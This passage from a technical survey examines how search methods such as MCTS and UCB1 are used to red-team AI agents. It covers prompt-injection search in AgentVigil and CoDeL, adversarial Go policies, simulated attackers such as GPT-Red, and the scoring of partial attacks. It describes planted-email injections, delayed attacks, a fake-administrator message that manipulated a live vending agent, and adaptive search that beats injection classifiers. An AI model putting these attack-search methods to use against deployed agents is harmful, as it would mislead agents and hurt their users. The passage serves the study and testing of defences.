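where $m_x$ is the number of tasks tried, $s_x$ is the number of successful attacks, and $b_x$ is the number of those successes on tasks that no earlier text had broken. The factor $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus for new tasks. If a text succeeds on 6 of 20 tasks, 2 of them newly broken, and $\kappa$ is 0.5, its score is (6 + 1) / 20 = 0.35.

The bonus encourages variety, since a text that breaks two hard tasks can score higher than one that breaks a few easy tasks that earlier texts already broke. But it also depends on the order of testing. Early texts get bonuses for the easy tasks, and the program never recalculates their scores, so an identical text tried in the last iteration would score lower.

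To choose the next text, the program compares all the texts in the tree using UCB1, the bandit rule from which Kocsis and Szepesvári built UCT. Leaving out a small constant, the rule is

$$\text{UCB1}(x)=\text{score}(x)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_x}}$$

where $n_x$ is the visit count of text $x$ and $N$ is the sum of all visit counts. After each trial, the program adds one visit to every ancestor of the new text.

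### How far AgentVigil plans ahead

Wang and colleagues call their method "MCTS-based", but it lacks two of the usual features. It has no rollouts, which is reasonable because every text is a complete attack and running the agent gives the result directly. It also doesn't pass scores up the tree, which is the more important omission.

Suppose text A scores 0.3 and a variant of A scores 0.6. Ordinary MCTS would average the two scores, raising A's value to 0.45 and making the search more likely to explore A's other variants. In AgentVigil, A's score stays at 0.3 while its visit count rises, so its exploration bonus shrinks. A text therefore loses priority at the same rate whether its descendants score well or badly, although the search can still build on a successful variant, which has its own score.

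The effect of the exploration bonus is also somewhat uncertain, because the published pseudocode doesn't give the starting visit count of a new text. If the count is zero, and the small constant in the formula is there to prevent division by zero, every text that the program hasn't altered gets an enormous bonus. The program would always pick the best-scoring unaltered text and would rarely, if ever, return to one it had already altered. With a starting count of one, the rule would behave much more like ordinary UCB1.

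AgentVigil is therefore closer to a bandit search over a growing pool of texts than to tree planning. Its tree records which text each variant came from, and its main effect is to spread the search across groups of related texts. Wang and colleagues say they chose UCB1 over UCT because each evaluation is resource-intensive and they wanted to avoid a deep tree. This approach should work well if good texts usually have good variants, but it would work badly if an attack needs two changes and the first one makes it worse, which is the kind of problem lookahead is meant to solve.

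### AgentVigil's results

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a set of web-browsing tasks with planted content. They ran ten iterations on each, with three new texts per iteration on AgentDojo and ten on VWA-adv.

| Attack | AgentDojo, o3-mini | VWA-adv, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's handwritten attacks | 38% | 36% |
| AgentVigil's starting texts | 63% | 54% |
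| AgentVigil after the search | 71% | 70% |

AgentVigil's attacks succeeded nearly twice as often as the handwritten ones, but much of the gain came from its starting texts. On AgentDojo, the starting texts added 25 percentage points and the search added 8. On VWA-adv, the starting texts added 18 points and the search added 16. Comparing only the handwritten attacks with the full method would therefore greatly overstate the search's contribution.

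The search's progress curves show coverage, the share of tasks that at least one text has broken so far, which cannot fall as the program adds texts. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five best texts for VWA-adv, the success rate was 60%, counting a task as broken if any of the five worked. Five independent texts that each work on 20% of tasks would together break 67% of them, but an attacker who can plant only one email would succeed 20% of the time.

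The success rate also varied widely by kind of task. On AgentDojo tasks held back from the search, it was 97% for Slack, 60% for the workspace tools (the closest match to the toy agent) and 38% for banking. The handwritten attacks reached 70%, 22% and 23%, in the same order.

Wang and colleagues then tried the five best texts on the held-back tasks with several different models.

| Benchmark | Model | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil |
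|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (used in the search) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (used in the search) | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| VWA-adv | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 50% | 67% |
| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The paper describes this as strong transfer, which is fair for new tasks with the same model, but the results for other models are mixed. In three of the six cases, the texts did worse than the handwritten attacks, or would have misled a tester into thinking the model was safer than it was. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler attacks. These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date. Even a newer version of o3-mini, from January 2025, changed the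 comparison. The handwritten attacks did better against it, and AgentVigil's lead on the search tasks fell from 33 points to between 22 and 26, depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures is used.

The defence results have a similar limitation, because the search ran against undefended agents. On AgentDojo, the texts it produced succeeded more often than handwritten attacks against an injection detector (25% vs 13%) and against markers around tool outputs (49% vs 36%), but less often when the agent repeated the user's instructions after each tool call (12% vs 21%). Results can be very different when the search runs against defended agents, as it did in the work of Ma and colleagues. PIGuard, an injection classifier, blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28% of attacks got through after the search had adapted to it.

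To see what the search contributed, Wang and colleagues replaced both the scoring and the selection rule with a uniformly random choice of text, and coverage rose markedly more slowly. This is a better comparison than most of those for conversational attacks, since both versions start from the same texts and alter them in the same ways. But because it removes the scoring and the selection rule together, it doesn't separate the effect of the coverage bonus from that of UCB1. It also doesn't test the family tree against a simpler rule, such as always altering the text with the highest score.

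Noise in the scores makes the selection rule harder to assess. The program tried each new AgentDojo text on a random quarter of the user and injection tasks. If this means a quarter of the 142 combinations, each score comes from about 35 runs, and the score of a text that works half the time would typically be off by about eight percentage points. The search could easily select a text that scored well by chance over one that works more often.

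### CoDeL's layered tree

In *CODEL* (September 2026), Yang, Ou and colleagues use MCTS to find injections and then train the agent to resist them. They note a weakness in existing tests, where the planted text usually calls for a harmful action straight away. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the agent would carry on with several ordinary steps first, but kept the attacker's goal, the position of the text and the harmful tool the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 8.3% to 54.2% against the TSGuard defence, and from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

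CoDeL therefore rewards attacks for delay as well as success. If the agent reads the injection at step $t_{inj}$ and first acts on it at step $t_{dev}$, the normalised delay is

$$\tilde\Lambda=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ t_{dev}-t_{inj})}{\text{length of the longer run}}\right)$$

where the two runs are the attacked one and a clean run of the same task. Suppose the toy agent reads the planted email at step 2 and starts looking for the confidential file at step 5. If the attacked run has 8 steps and the clean run has 6, the delay is 3/8, or 0.375. A judge model finds the first deviation by comparing the runs, so a mistake by the judge changes the reward.

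Each task has its own tree with three levels of choice. The search first picks the step at which the agent will read the text, which Yang and colleagues call the injection round, then an attack method, and then a specific text. All three choices come before the agent starts work, so the levels are parts of one decision rather than successive moves. Splitting the decision helps because the results of different texts can show that a method or a position works well. In CoDeL, unlike in AgentVigil, successes count towards the nodes above them.

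At each level, the search tries unvisited children first and then takes the child $v$ of node $u$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{N_v^{succ}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of attacks through the child, $N_v^{succ}$ is the number of successful ones, $\tilde\Lambda_v$ is their average delay, and the constant $c$ is 1.414. The first term can rank attacks very differently from a plain success rate, as these invented figures show.

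| Method | Successes in 10 attacks | Average delay | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Method A always succeeds, but it does so immediately, so the first term of its score is the same as for a method that never succeeds. This scoring may be sensible when the aim is to collect subtle failures for training. A tester who wants to know how easily the agent can be misled should measure success separately, because the search may otherwise neglect the most reliable attack.

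Multiplying two fractions also makes the first term small compared with the exploration bonus. With 30 visits split equally between these three methods, the bonus is 0.82 for each. CoDeL runs 15 attacks per task in each training round, for at most 12 rounds, so one tree has at most 180 attacks. If the averages above held throughout, C would get about 82 of them, B about 57 and A about 41, so the rule would favour C only mildly. Much of CoDeL's improvement may instead come from its attacker model, GLM-5.2, which writes new attacks by altering and combining earlier ones.

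The first training round leaves even less room for selection. Following AgentVigil's approach, Yang and colleagues add up to 20 handmade starting methods to each tree, all aimed at the earliest step. If all 20 have distinct labels, 15 attacks are too few to try each one.

The search trees keep their counts when the defending agent is retrained. Yang and colleagues see these counts as a record of how each task has been breached so far, which lets the search move away from attacks that no longer work, but the shift is slow. If a method succeeds in 12 of its first 15 attacks and the retrained agent then resists it completely, its recorded success rate is still 40% after 15 failures and takes 45 failures to fall to 20%. Giving less weight to older results would fix this, but it could discard evidence about an attack that starts working again after a later update. Either way, the counts mix results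 from several versions of the agent, so a tester can't read them as success rates against the current version.

### What the search adds in CoDeL

The clearest evidence that CoDeL's attacker improves comes from a run in which Yang and colleagues never updated the defender, and the attack success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. CoDeL measures this rate over each round's attacks alone, so unlike AgentVigil's coverage, it doesn't rise automatically with the number of attempts.

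Without the delay term, the rate reached only about 51.0%, which is surprising because the search was then rewarding success alone. One possible explanation is that an attack the agent takes several steps to act on may be easier to turn into other successful attacks than one that works immediately. The gap may also partly reflect chance differences between two training runs.

When both sides learned, the success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. Yang and colleagues then tested the trained agents on held-out AgentDojo tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model.

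| Training | Attack success rate | User's task completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 43.2% |
| Static attack set in place of MCTS | 9.7% | 76.2% |
| MCTS without the delay term | 7.0% | 80.6% |
| Full CoDeL | 4.2% | 83.1% |

The version labelled "No MCTS" trains on AgentDojo's original, fixed attacks. The drop from 9.7% to 4.2% therefore shows the benefit of an attacker that adapts, but not that MCTS is a better way to adapt than some other search. A fairer test of MCTS would keep GLM-5.2 and the same number of attacks but choose the position, method and text at random. Another would use AutoDojo's search, which has no tree. In that search, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier texts, works out why they succeeded or failed, and writes the next one.

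During training, the static version's success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero, yet the finished agent still failed on 9.7% of the test attacks. The agent had learned to resist the attacks it was trained on without becoming equally resistant to others.

Full CoDeL has a milder version of the same problem. Attacks from AutoDojo, which was not used in training, succeeded 8.1% of the time, about twice the rate on the main test. The rate for Meta-SecAlign, the best of the other defences compared, was 18.9%. Yang and colleagues also tested the agent on 132 delayed attacks collected from the run with the fixed defender. CoDeL did best there too, but those attacks came from the same kind of search that supplied its training data, so the AutoDojo result is stronger evidence. All these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues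 leave open whether the approach works for larger ones.

### Searching the agent's own steps

*COMPASS* uses its tree to find where a run goes wrong. The branches are actions the search agent might take after a harmful request: writing a search query, extracting evidence from the results, or giving an answer. The tree therefore contains several moves in sequence, all made by the agent. A tester could do the same with the toy agent by keeping one planted email fixed and exploring what the agent might do after reading it. The agent might open the confidential folder in one branch and ask the employee first in another.

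Filters that check one step at a time did little to make the search agent safer. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, an untrained search agent gave harmful answers to 52.1% of the test requests. Filtering out unsafe queries reduced this only to 43.5%, and filtering the retrieved documents only to 45.4%.

For each request, *COMPASS* runs 48 simulations of up to six steps. It selects branches with UCT, but a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, estimates the value of unfinished runs in place of compute-intensive rollouts. If a finished run scores at least 0.7 for attack success, the algorithm marks the earliest step that also reached 0.7 as the first risky one. The agent then writes a safer alternative to that step and is trained to prefer the alternative. *COMPASS* also marks later steps in the same run and suspicious steps in runs that ended harmlessly.

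After this training, the harmful rate fell to 18.0%, compared with 28.1% when the training examples came from unguided sampling with the same training method and amount of data. This is closer to the comparison missing from CoDeL, because both versions generate new runs and differ in how they explore. The evidence is still indirect, because the harmful rate reflects the safety of the trained agent, not how many failures each search found. Standard MCTS, without the value estimates, also produced a less safe agent than *COMPASS* and took 23.82 GPU hours to generate the data, while *COMPASS* took 15.74.

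The marked steps depend on DeepSeek-V3.2's judgement. When Qwen3-Max rescored 208 of the intermediate steps, the two models agreed for 74.5% of them on whether the step was high-risk. On a set of 48 steps, DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the consensus of five human researchers 85.4% of the time. A tester can start reading a long log at the first marked step, but should check the steps around it before deciding what caused the failure.

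## Replacing real interaction with simulated rollouts

Nearly all of the searches described so far, including LLaVAShield's rollouts, run the real target agent at every step. This takes time and money, and if the agent uses tools, it can cause the harm that the tester wants to prevent. A tester can instead search against a substitute and try only the most promising attacks on the real agent. The substitute then has to behave like the real agent on the attack sequences that the search selects, which are rarely typical.

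### Searching against a copy of a Go program

Go is convenient for studying simulated opponents because the attacker knows the rules exactly and can reset the board at will, so only the other player has to be simulated. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo by exploiting its mistakes rather than playing well. Both programs choose their moves with MCTS guided by neural networks.

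An ordinary Go program assumes in its search that the opponent picks moves the way the program itself would. That assumption is useless for setting traps, because the search expects the opponent to avoid any trap that the program would avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore built *adversarial MCTS*, which consults a copy of KataGo's network whenever it is KataGo's turn:

$$\text{next move}(h)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_a\ \text{PUCT}(a) & \text{if the adversary is to move}\\ \text{a random draw from } \pi^v(\cdot\mid h) & \text{if KataGo is to move}\end{cases}$$

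Here $\pi^v(\cdot\mid h)$ is the probability that KataGo's network gives to each move in position $h$. The search samples a new move every time it passes through one of KataGo's turns, so these turns work like the chance nodes that a conversation tree needs for an agent's replies. The attacker must be able to run the network on any position but doesn't need to see its weights.

KataGo normally searches before it moves, so sampling a move from its network only approximates how it plays. Wang and colleagues describe four ways to simulate KataGo's turn.

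| Variant | How it simulates KataGo's move | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sample (S) | Draws from the network's move probabilities | Lowest |
| More accurate sample (S++) | First averages the probabilities over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does | Up to 8 times as much per simulated move |
| Recursive (R) | Runs KataGo's own tree search | Multiplied by KataGo's search budget |
| Victim model (VM), proposed only | Draws from a copy of the network retrained to predict KataGo's moves against the adversary | Same as S during play, plus the training; needs the weights |

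The recursive variant is close to exact but quickly becomes impractical. Go programmers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. If KataGo uses 4,096 visits, simulating it fully makes the adversary's search require about 4,096 times as much computation.

Simulating the victim inaccurately can make an attack much less effective. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by leading it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo eight visits per move, the same adversary won 88% of games using the recursive variant, which simulates KataGo's search, and 15% using the sample variant, which treats KataGo as if it did not search.

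The second adversary depended much less on accurate simulation. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that KataGo usually fails to detect until about one move before the capture. Using the sample variant with 600 visits, this adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a strongly superhuman level, and 72% of 50 games against KataGo at ten million visits. The recursive variant did no better in tests up to 128 KataGo visits, probably because KataGo misjudges the ring with or without search, so a simulation without search makes the same mistake as the real program. Amateur players still beat this adversary.

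Simulating the wrong program was more damaging. When the adversary played two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but its search still predicted KataGo's moves, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Yet human players who learned the ring attack have beaten both programs with it, so both have the weakness. A tester who saw only the 6.1% win rate could have concluded that Leela Zero was fairly safe.

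Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) groups the attack with another search-based method, ISMCTS-BR, and describes the tree search in both as computationally demanding.

### What happened when the Go programs were defended

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. After this change, the adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games even at 4,096 visits.

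In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was to train KataGo networks for longer on known attack positions. The second was to train their own version through nine rounds against newly trained adversaries. The third was to replace the network's design with a vision transformer, to see whether the original design caused the weakness. New adversaries beat all three, and the transformer also lost to ring attacks.

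| Defended program | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Leads KataGo to give away two stones | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits | Not stated with this result |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 42% at 65,536 visits | 26% |
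| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits | Under 5% |

In the nine-round experiment, each defended program usually beat the adversary it had trained against, provided it used at least 16 visits, but it lost to the adversary with fresh access to it. This is a reason to rebuild an AI agent's simulator after every update to the agent. A search against an outdated simulator will keep producing attacks that no longer work, and it may miss small variants that do.

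### Four substitutes for a language-model agent

An AI agent is harder to simulate than a Go program, since its behaviour depends on its tools and data as well as its model. The table lists the usual substitutes, from most to least faithful.

| Substitute | What it saves | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resettable copy of the whole agent in a sandbox | Real-world harm and repeated set-up | The agent's code, settings and tools, or its developer's help |
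| Real model with simulated tools | The work of building and restoring real services | The model, the agent's instructions and its tool descriptions |
| Cheaper stand-in model | Most of the price of model calls, and attempts against the real agent | None to the target during the search |
| Language model that predicts the target's replies | All calls to the target during the search | Transcripts of the target, for training or as examples |

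A sandbox is an environment where the agent's actions can't affect anything outside it. A sandboxed copy of the toy agent makes as many model calls as the original, and its errors come from small differences between the sandbox and the real environment. If the copy's mailbox holds ten emails and the employee's holds thousands, the agent may be more likely to read a planted email in the test than in real use. The copy might also lack the company's mail filter, which would have stopped the file.

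Simulated tools are faster to build, and a program or a language model can generate their output. But if a simulated mail tool always reports success, testers won't see that the real one prompts the employee to confirm. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an automated attacker that OpenAI trained largely in environments with simulated tools, including an imitation email service. They note that one of their robustness tests overstates real attackers' success rates because it leaves out the safeguards around the model.

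Searching against a stand-in model is useful only if the attacks it finds transfer to the real target. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the texts that AgentVigil found using o3-mini did worse than handwritten attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker against nine fixed models, then tried each model's successful attacks on the other eight, where they were often much less effective. Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that attacks found on Llama-2-7B succeeded 75.8% of the time on Vicuna-7B, while attacks found on Vicuna-7B succeeded 3.5% of the time on Llama-2-7B. Vicuna is a much easier target. It complies with 20% of harmful requests without any attack, while Llama complies with none. Searching against a stand-in that refuses too little therefore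 probably reveals very little about how to attack a careful target.

A predictor of the target's replies saves the most real interaction but is the hardest to trust. If the toy agent breaks its rule in 1% of conversations, 1,000 transcripts contain about ten violations. A predictor that always forecasts a refusal would be right 99% of the time and would never lead the search to an attack. Value probes predict only how a line of conversation will end, without generating the replies.

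### The world model in Better Red Teaming

In planning research, a *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Chen and colleagues use the term for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B in their tree search, which they describe as simulating the long-term results of actions. According to their implementation notes, however, this model writes the next test prompt when the search expands a node. The reward then depends on the real target's output, so in practice the model acts as the attacker and the search still queries the target.

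An action in this search is an instruction about how to write the prompt, such as to make it concise, fragmented or ambiguous. Fine-tuning maximises

$$I(Y;A\mid X)+\alpha B(Y)$$

where $X$ is the original request, $A$ the writing instruction and $Y$ the text that the model produces. The first term is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the text reveals about the instruction behind it once the request is known. The second rewards variety in wording and meaning. (In this formula a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to variety, although the paper's explanation has it the other way round.)

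Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so the training uses an estimate that cannot exceed it on average. For a text $y_j$ written under instruction $a_j$, one half of the estimate is

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,a_j)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_j\mid x,a_k)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the text and $n$ is the number of instructions. Suppose there are two instructions, and the text has a probability of 0.09 under its own and 0.01 under the other. The average is 0.05, so the term is log(0.09/0.05), or about 0.59. If the model ignored its instructions, both probabilities would be equal and the term would be 0. The other half of the estimate compares different texts under the same instruction.

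This objective does not reward predicting the target's reply correctly. It trains a model to follow writing instructions and vary its output. Both abilities are useful in an attacker model, but a good score is no evidence that the model can simulate the target.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on ten older chat models, using harmful requests from HarmBench. It had the highest success rate on eight of them, by margins of 0.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Its success rates ranged from 92.0% on Vicuna-13B to 4.7% on Claude 2.1. On GPT-4 Turbo it reached 45.1%, which the paper presents as state of the art, though its table lists TAP at 45.6%. Attacks found on other models and then tried on Claude 2.1 succeeded 12.7% and 15.4% of the time, about three times as often as the direct search. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the transfer figures may count only attacks that had already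 worked elsewhere.

On Vicuna-7B, removing fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 90.0% to 51.8% and raised the average number of queries from 14.1 to 25.4. Removing MCTS lowered the success rate to 0.0%, which is hard to believe because plain requests with no attack succeed 20.0% of the time on the same model. That test probably didn't run a working attack with only the tree removed, so its result can't show how much the tree contributes.

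### Why some steps are hard to undo

In a plain chat, the search returns to an earlier node by replaying the saved transcript, and the tester has to send the agent's old replies along with the tester's own old messages. If the interface accepts only the tester's messages, the agent will write new replies, and the conversation may diverge. If each new reply has an 80% chance of being the same kind as the original, a five-turn replay reaches an equivalent node only 33% of the time.

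Tools make it harder to return to an earlier turn. Suppose the toy agent deletes a draft, saves a note to its memory and emails a file to an outside address, and the search then returns to the turn before these actions. The transcript at that turn describes a folder that still contains the draft. Unless the tester restores the folder, the memory and the mailbox, the agent's environment will contradict its transcript. The tester may also need to reset the clock and any limits on tool use.

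Inside the sandbox, the tester can usually undo an agent's actions with snapshots, saving the state of the whole environment at a node and loading it whenever the search returns there. Systems outside the sandbox are harder to reset. If the agent has sent someone a file, the tester could ask the recipient to delete it, but that doesn't undo the sending, and the recipient has still seen the file. It is better to prevent the effect, for instance with a test mail server that records outgoing messages without delivering them. If the search needs the recipient's answer, the tester must then simulate that person too.

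Snapshots also save work when every attack enters at the same point. Suppose a task takes 12 steps and the agent reads the planted email at step 5. Running 100 attacks from the start takes 1,200 steps, while running them from a snapshot taken after step 4 takes 804, including the 4 opening steps. Wallace and colleagues do something similar in training by placing each finished attack at a fixed point in the run and resuming the agent from there. However, all the results depend on one set of opening steps, much as a tree with a single stored reply depends on that reply. Using a few snapshots from different clean runs would reduce this dependence.

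### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI has attacked its own products using language models that are trained by reinforcement learning and practice in simulation. These attackers learn to plan and revise an attack from the rewards of many earlier attempts. They do not use MCTS, so they have no tree with visit counts and no selection rule such as UCT.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attacker model that targets the Atlas browser agent, which can click and type for its user. Before submitting a final attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times. This feedback is much more detailed than AgentVigil's, which only shows whether an attack succeeded. OpenAI deliberately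 gives its attacker access to the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers can't see.

According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the browser agent against the new attacks, released the updated model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The account doesn't include success rates or compare the simulator with the live browser. It is good evidence that simulated practice can find serious failures, but it doesn't show how many simulated failures were real or how much safer the update made the agent.

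GPT-Red, from July 2026, is the later and much better documented attacker. It trained alongside a varied group of defending models, so both sides kept adapting. In the usual training case, it may change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It sends draft attacks to the defender and sees the results, often including the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Only the final attack earns a reward, and the training discards the trial runs. GPT-Red can also write code to generate and compare variants, so it does search, but it improvises the procedure.

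OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test of the system on an internal copy of a public prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Practice runs against the defender account for part of this gap. Wallace and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had no access to the defender, and considerably better when it did.

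The most useful test of simulation involved an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated agent that, in OpenAI's words, "closely mirrors the real world deployment". It then attacked the live agent, trying to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three goals with a message that falsely appeared to come from a trusted administrator.

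This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a deployed agent, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that happens. If each goal independently had only a 37% chance of carrying over, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty. The goals also weren't fully independent, since they shared a target and probably a method. Neither document includes the number of attacks that worked in simulation but failed on the live agent.

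OpenAI later used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself rather than in a tool result. The Go programs trained against a known adversary also did well against it, but then lost to new ones. Wallace and colleagues offer some evidence beyond GPT-Red's attacks. After they corrected one grading error, GPT-5.6 had also resisted every human attack in the competition's dataset, although those attacks were written for older models.

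### How simulator errors add up

A simulator that predicts single replies well can still be poor at predicting whole conversations. Suppose it gets the agent's reply right on 90% of turns, where "right" means that the reply is of the correct kind, such as a refusal or a request for confirmation. If errors are independent, the chance that it reproduces a six-turn line without a mistake is

$$0.9^6\approx 0.53$$

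so nearly half of the simulated lines go wrong somewhere. The table shows how quickly the figure falls in longer conversations.

| Accuracy per turn | 3 turns | 6 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |

To reproduce 90% of six-turn lines, the simulator would need to be right on about 98.3% of turns.

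The 53% figure assumes that errors on different turns are independent, which may not hold. A simulator with 90% accuracy on every turn could reproduce anywhere from 40% of six-turn lines, if no conversation contained two errors, to 90%, if all the errors fell in the same few conversations. Some errors are also harmless, since an attack can succeed even if the agent's third reply differs slightly from the simulated one. The 53% is therefore a rough guide to how much of a line to believe, not an estimate of how many simulated attacks will work.

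That second number is often far lower, because successful attacks are rare and a search collects apparent successes. Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 lines, of which 20 would work on the real agent. The simulator correctly predicts success for 90% of these, or 18, but also predicts success for 5% of the 980 lines that wouldn't work, or 49. Only 27% of the 67 simulated successes are therefore real. With the same simulator, this share falls as the agent becomes better defended. If only two of the 1,000 lines would work, about 3% of the simulated successes would be real.

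Tree search makes this worse than random sampling would, because it exploits a simulator's mistakes just as it exploits a judge's. A longer search can produce many near-identical attacks that all fail on the real agent.

### Checking simulated successes on the real agent

The search can use a simulated target as long as the final score is measured on the real one. In Go, Wang and colleagues predicted KataGo's moves during the search but measured win rates in games against KataGo itself. For an AI agent, the attack success rate should count only runs on the real agent, or on a full sandboxed copy if live tests would be unsafe.

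To check how far to trust the simulator, the tester can take a random sample of the simulated successes and run each on the real agent from a freshly restored state. If 12 of 40 work, the estimated transfer rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. The sample needs to be random because the top-scoring attacks may be either the strongest ones or the ones the simulator misjudged most. One run per attack is enough to estimate the overall rate, but an attack that fails needs repeat runs before the tester rules it out.

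A tester can rerun a simulated multi-turn attack on the real agent in two ways, which can give very different results. The tester can send exactly the messages that worked in simulation, which tests whether that script still works. But if the real agent's second reply differs from the simulated one, the third message may make no sense. Alternatively, the attacker model can keep the same plan and rewrite its messages in response to the real replies. This is closer to what a real attacker would do, but any success is then partly due to the extra adaptation and partly to the simulated search.

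Attacks that fail in the simulator need checking too, because the search doesn't pursue them. If the tester runs 60 of them, chosen at random, on the real agent and none works, almost 5% of all such attacks could still work. In the example with 1,000 lines, 933 fail in the simulator, so they could include up to about 45 working attacks, more than twice as many as the simulator found.

These runs also show where the simulator starts to go wrong. For each line, the tester can record the first turn at which the real reply differs in kind from the simulated one. If the two nearly always agree for three turns but often differ on the fourth, the search can simulate three turns and then switch to the real agent. The tester can also train the simulator on the real replies, but should keep some lines out of that training, or the next check will make the simulator look better than it is.

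## Scoring unfinished lines of attack

A search can't play every conversation to the end, whether it runs the real agent or a simulator. It has to choose which unfinished conversations to continue, so it needs a score for conversations in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

Scoring only the final outcome gives the search very little information, because nearly every attempt scores 0. If 2% of rollouts succeed, there is a 55% chance that the first 30 all fail. Every node then has an average of 0, so UCT can only choose the message it has tried the fewest times.

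### Present scores, forecasts and learned values

LLaVAShield uses a *present score*, in which a judge rates how far the target has already gone. This works badly for messages that only set up a later request. Suppose that after three turns the toy agent has refused a direct request in one conversation, and in another has accepted a false premise that will make a later request look routine. No file has moved in either, so both may score close to 0, although the second conversation is much more useful to an attacker.

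A tester can instead ask the judge to *forecast* how strongly the target will show the unwanted behaviour in the next few turns. *Value Probes* uses both kinds of score. Its forecasting prompt tells the judge to give a high score if the target is softening or going along with the premise, even if the behaviour hasn't appeared yet. Both prompts tell the judge to score the target's replies and not the attacker's intentions, because even heavy pressure isn't progress if the target keeps refusing.

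A *learned value estimate* is a prediction based on earlier conversations whose later scores are already known.

| Score | What it measures | Cost per node | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present score | How far the agent has gone | One judge call | Undervalues preparation |
| Forecast | How far the judge expects the agent to go | One or more judge calls | Mistakes friendly replies for progress |
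| Learned value | How similar conversations continued in the training data | Very little, after training | Unreliable on unfamiliar conversations |

### Mean and maximum backups

Training a value estimate requires a value for every node in the earlier conversations. *Value Probes* calculates these values from the ends of each tree back to the root, using one of two formulas:

$$V_{\text{mean}}(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\operatorname*{mean}_{s'}V_{\text{mean}}(s'),\qquad V_{\text{max}}(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\max_{s'}V_{\text{max}}(s')$$

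Here $r(s)$ is the judge's current score for node $s$, and $s'$ stands for each node one turn later. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, so each turn of delay reduces a score's contribution by 10%. At the end of a conversation, the value equals $r(s)$.

Suppose a conversation S scores 0.1 and has two continuations, A and B, which both score 0.2. A has two possible endings, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, while both of B's endings score 0.6.

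| Node | Mean backup | Maximum backup |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01 |
| B | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.74 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.74 |
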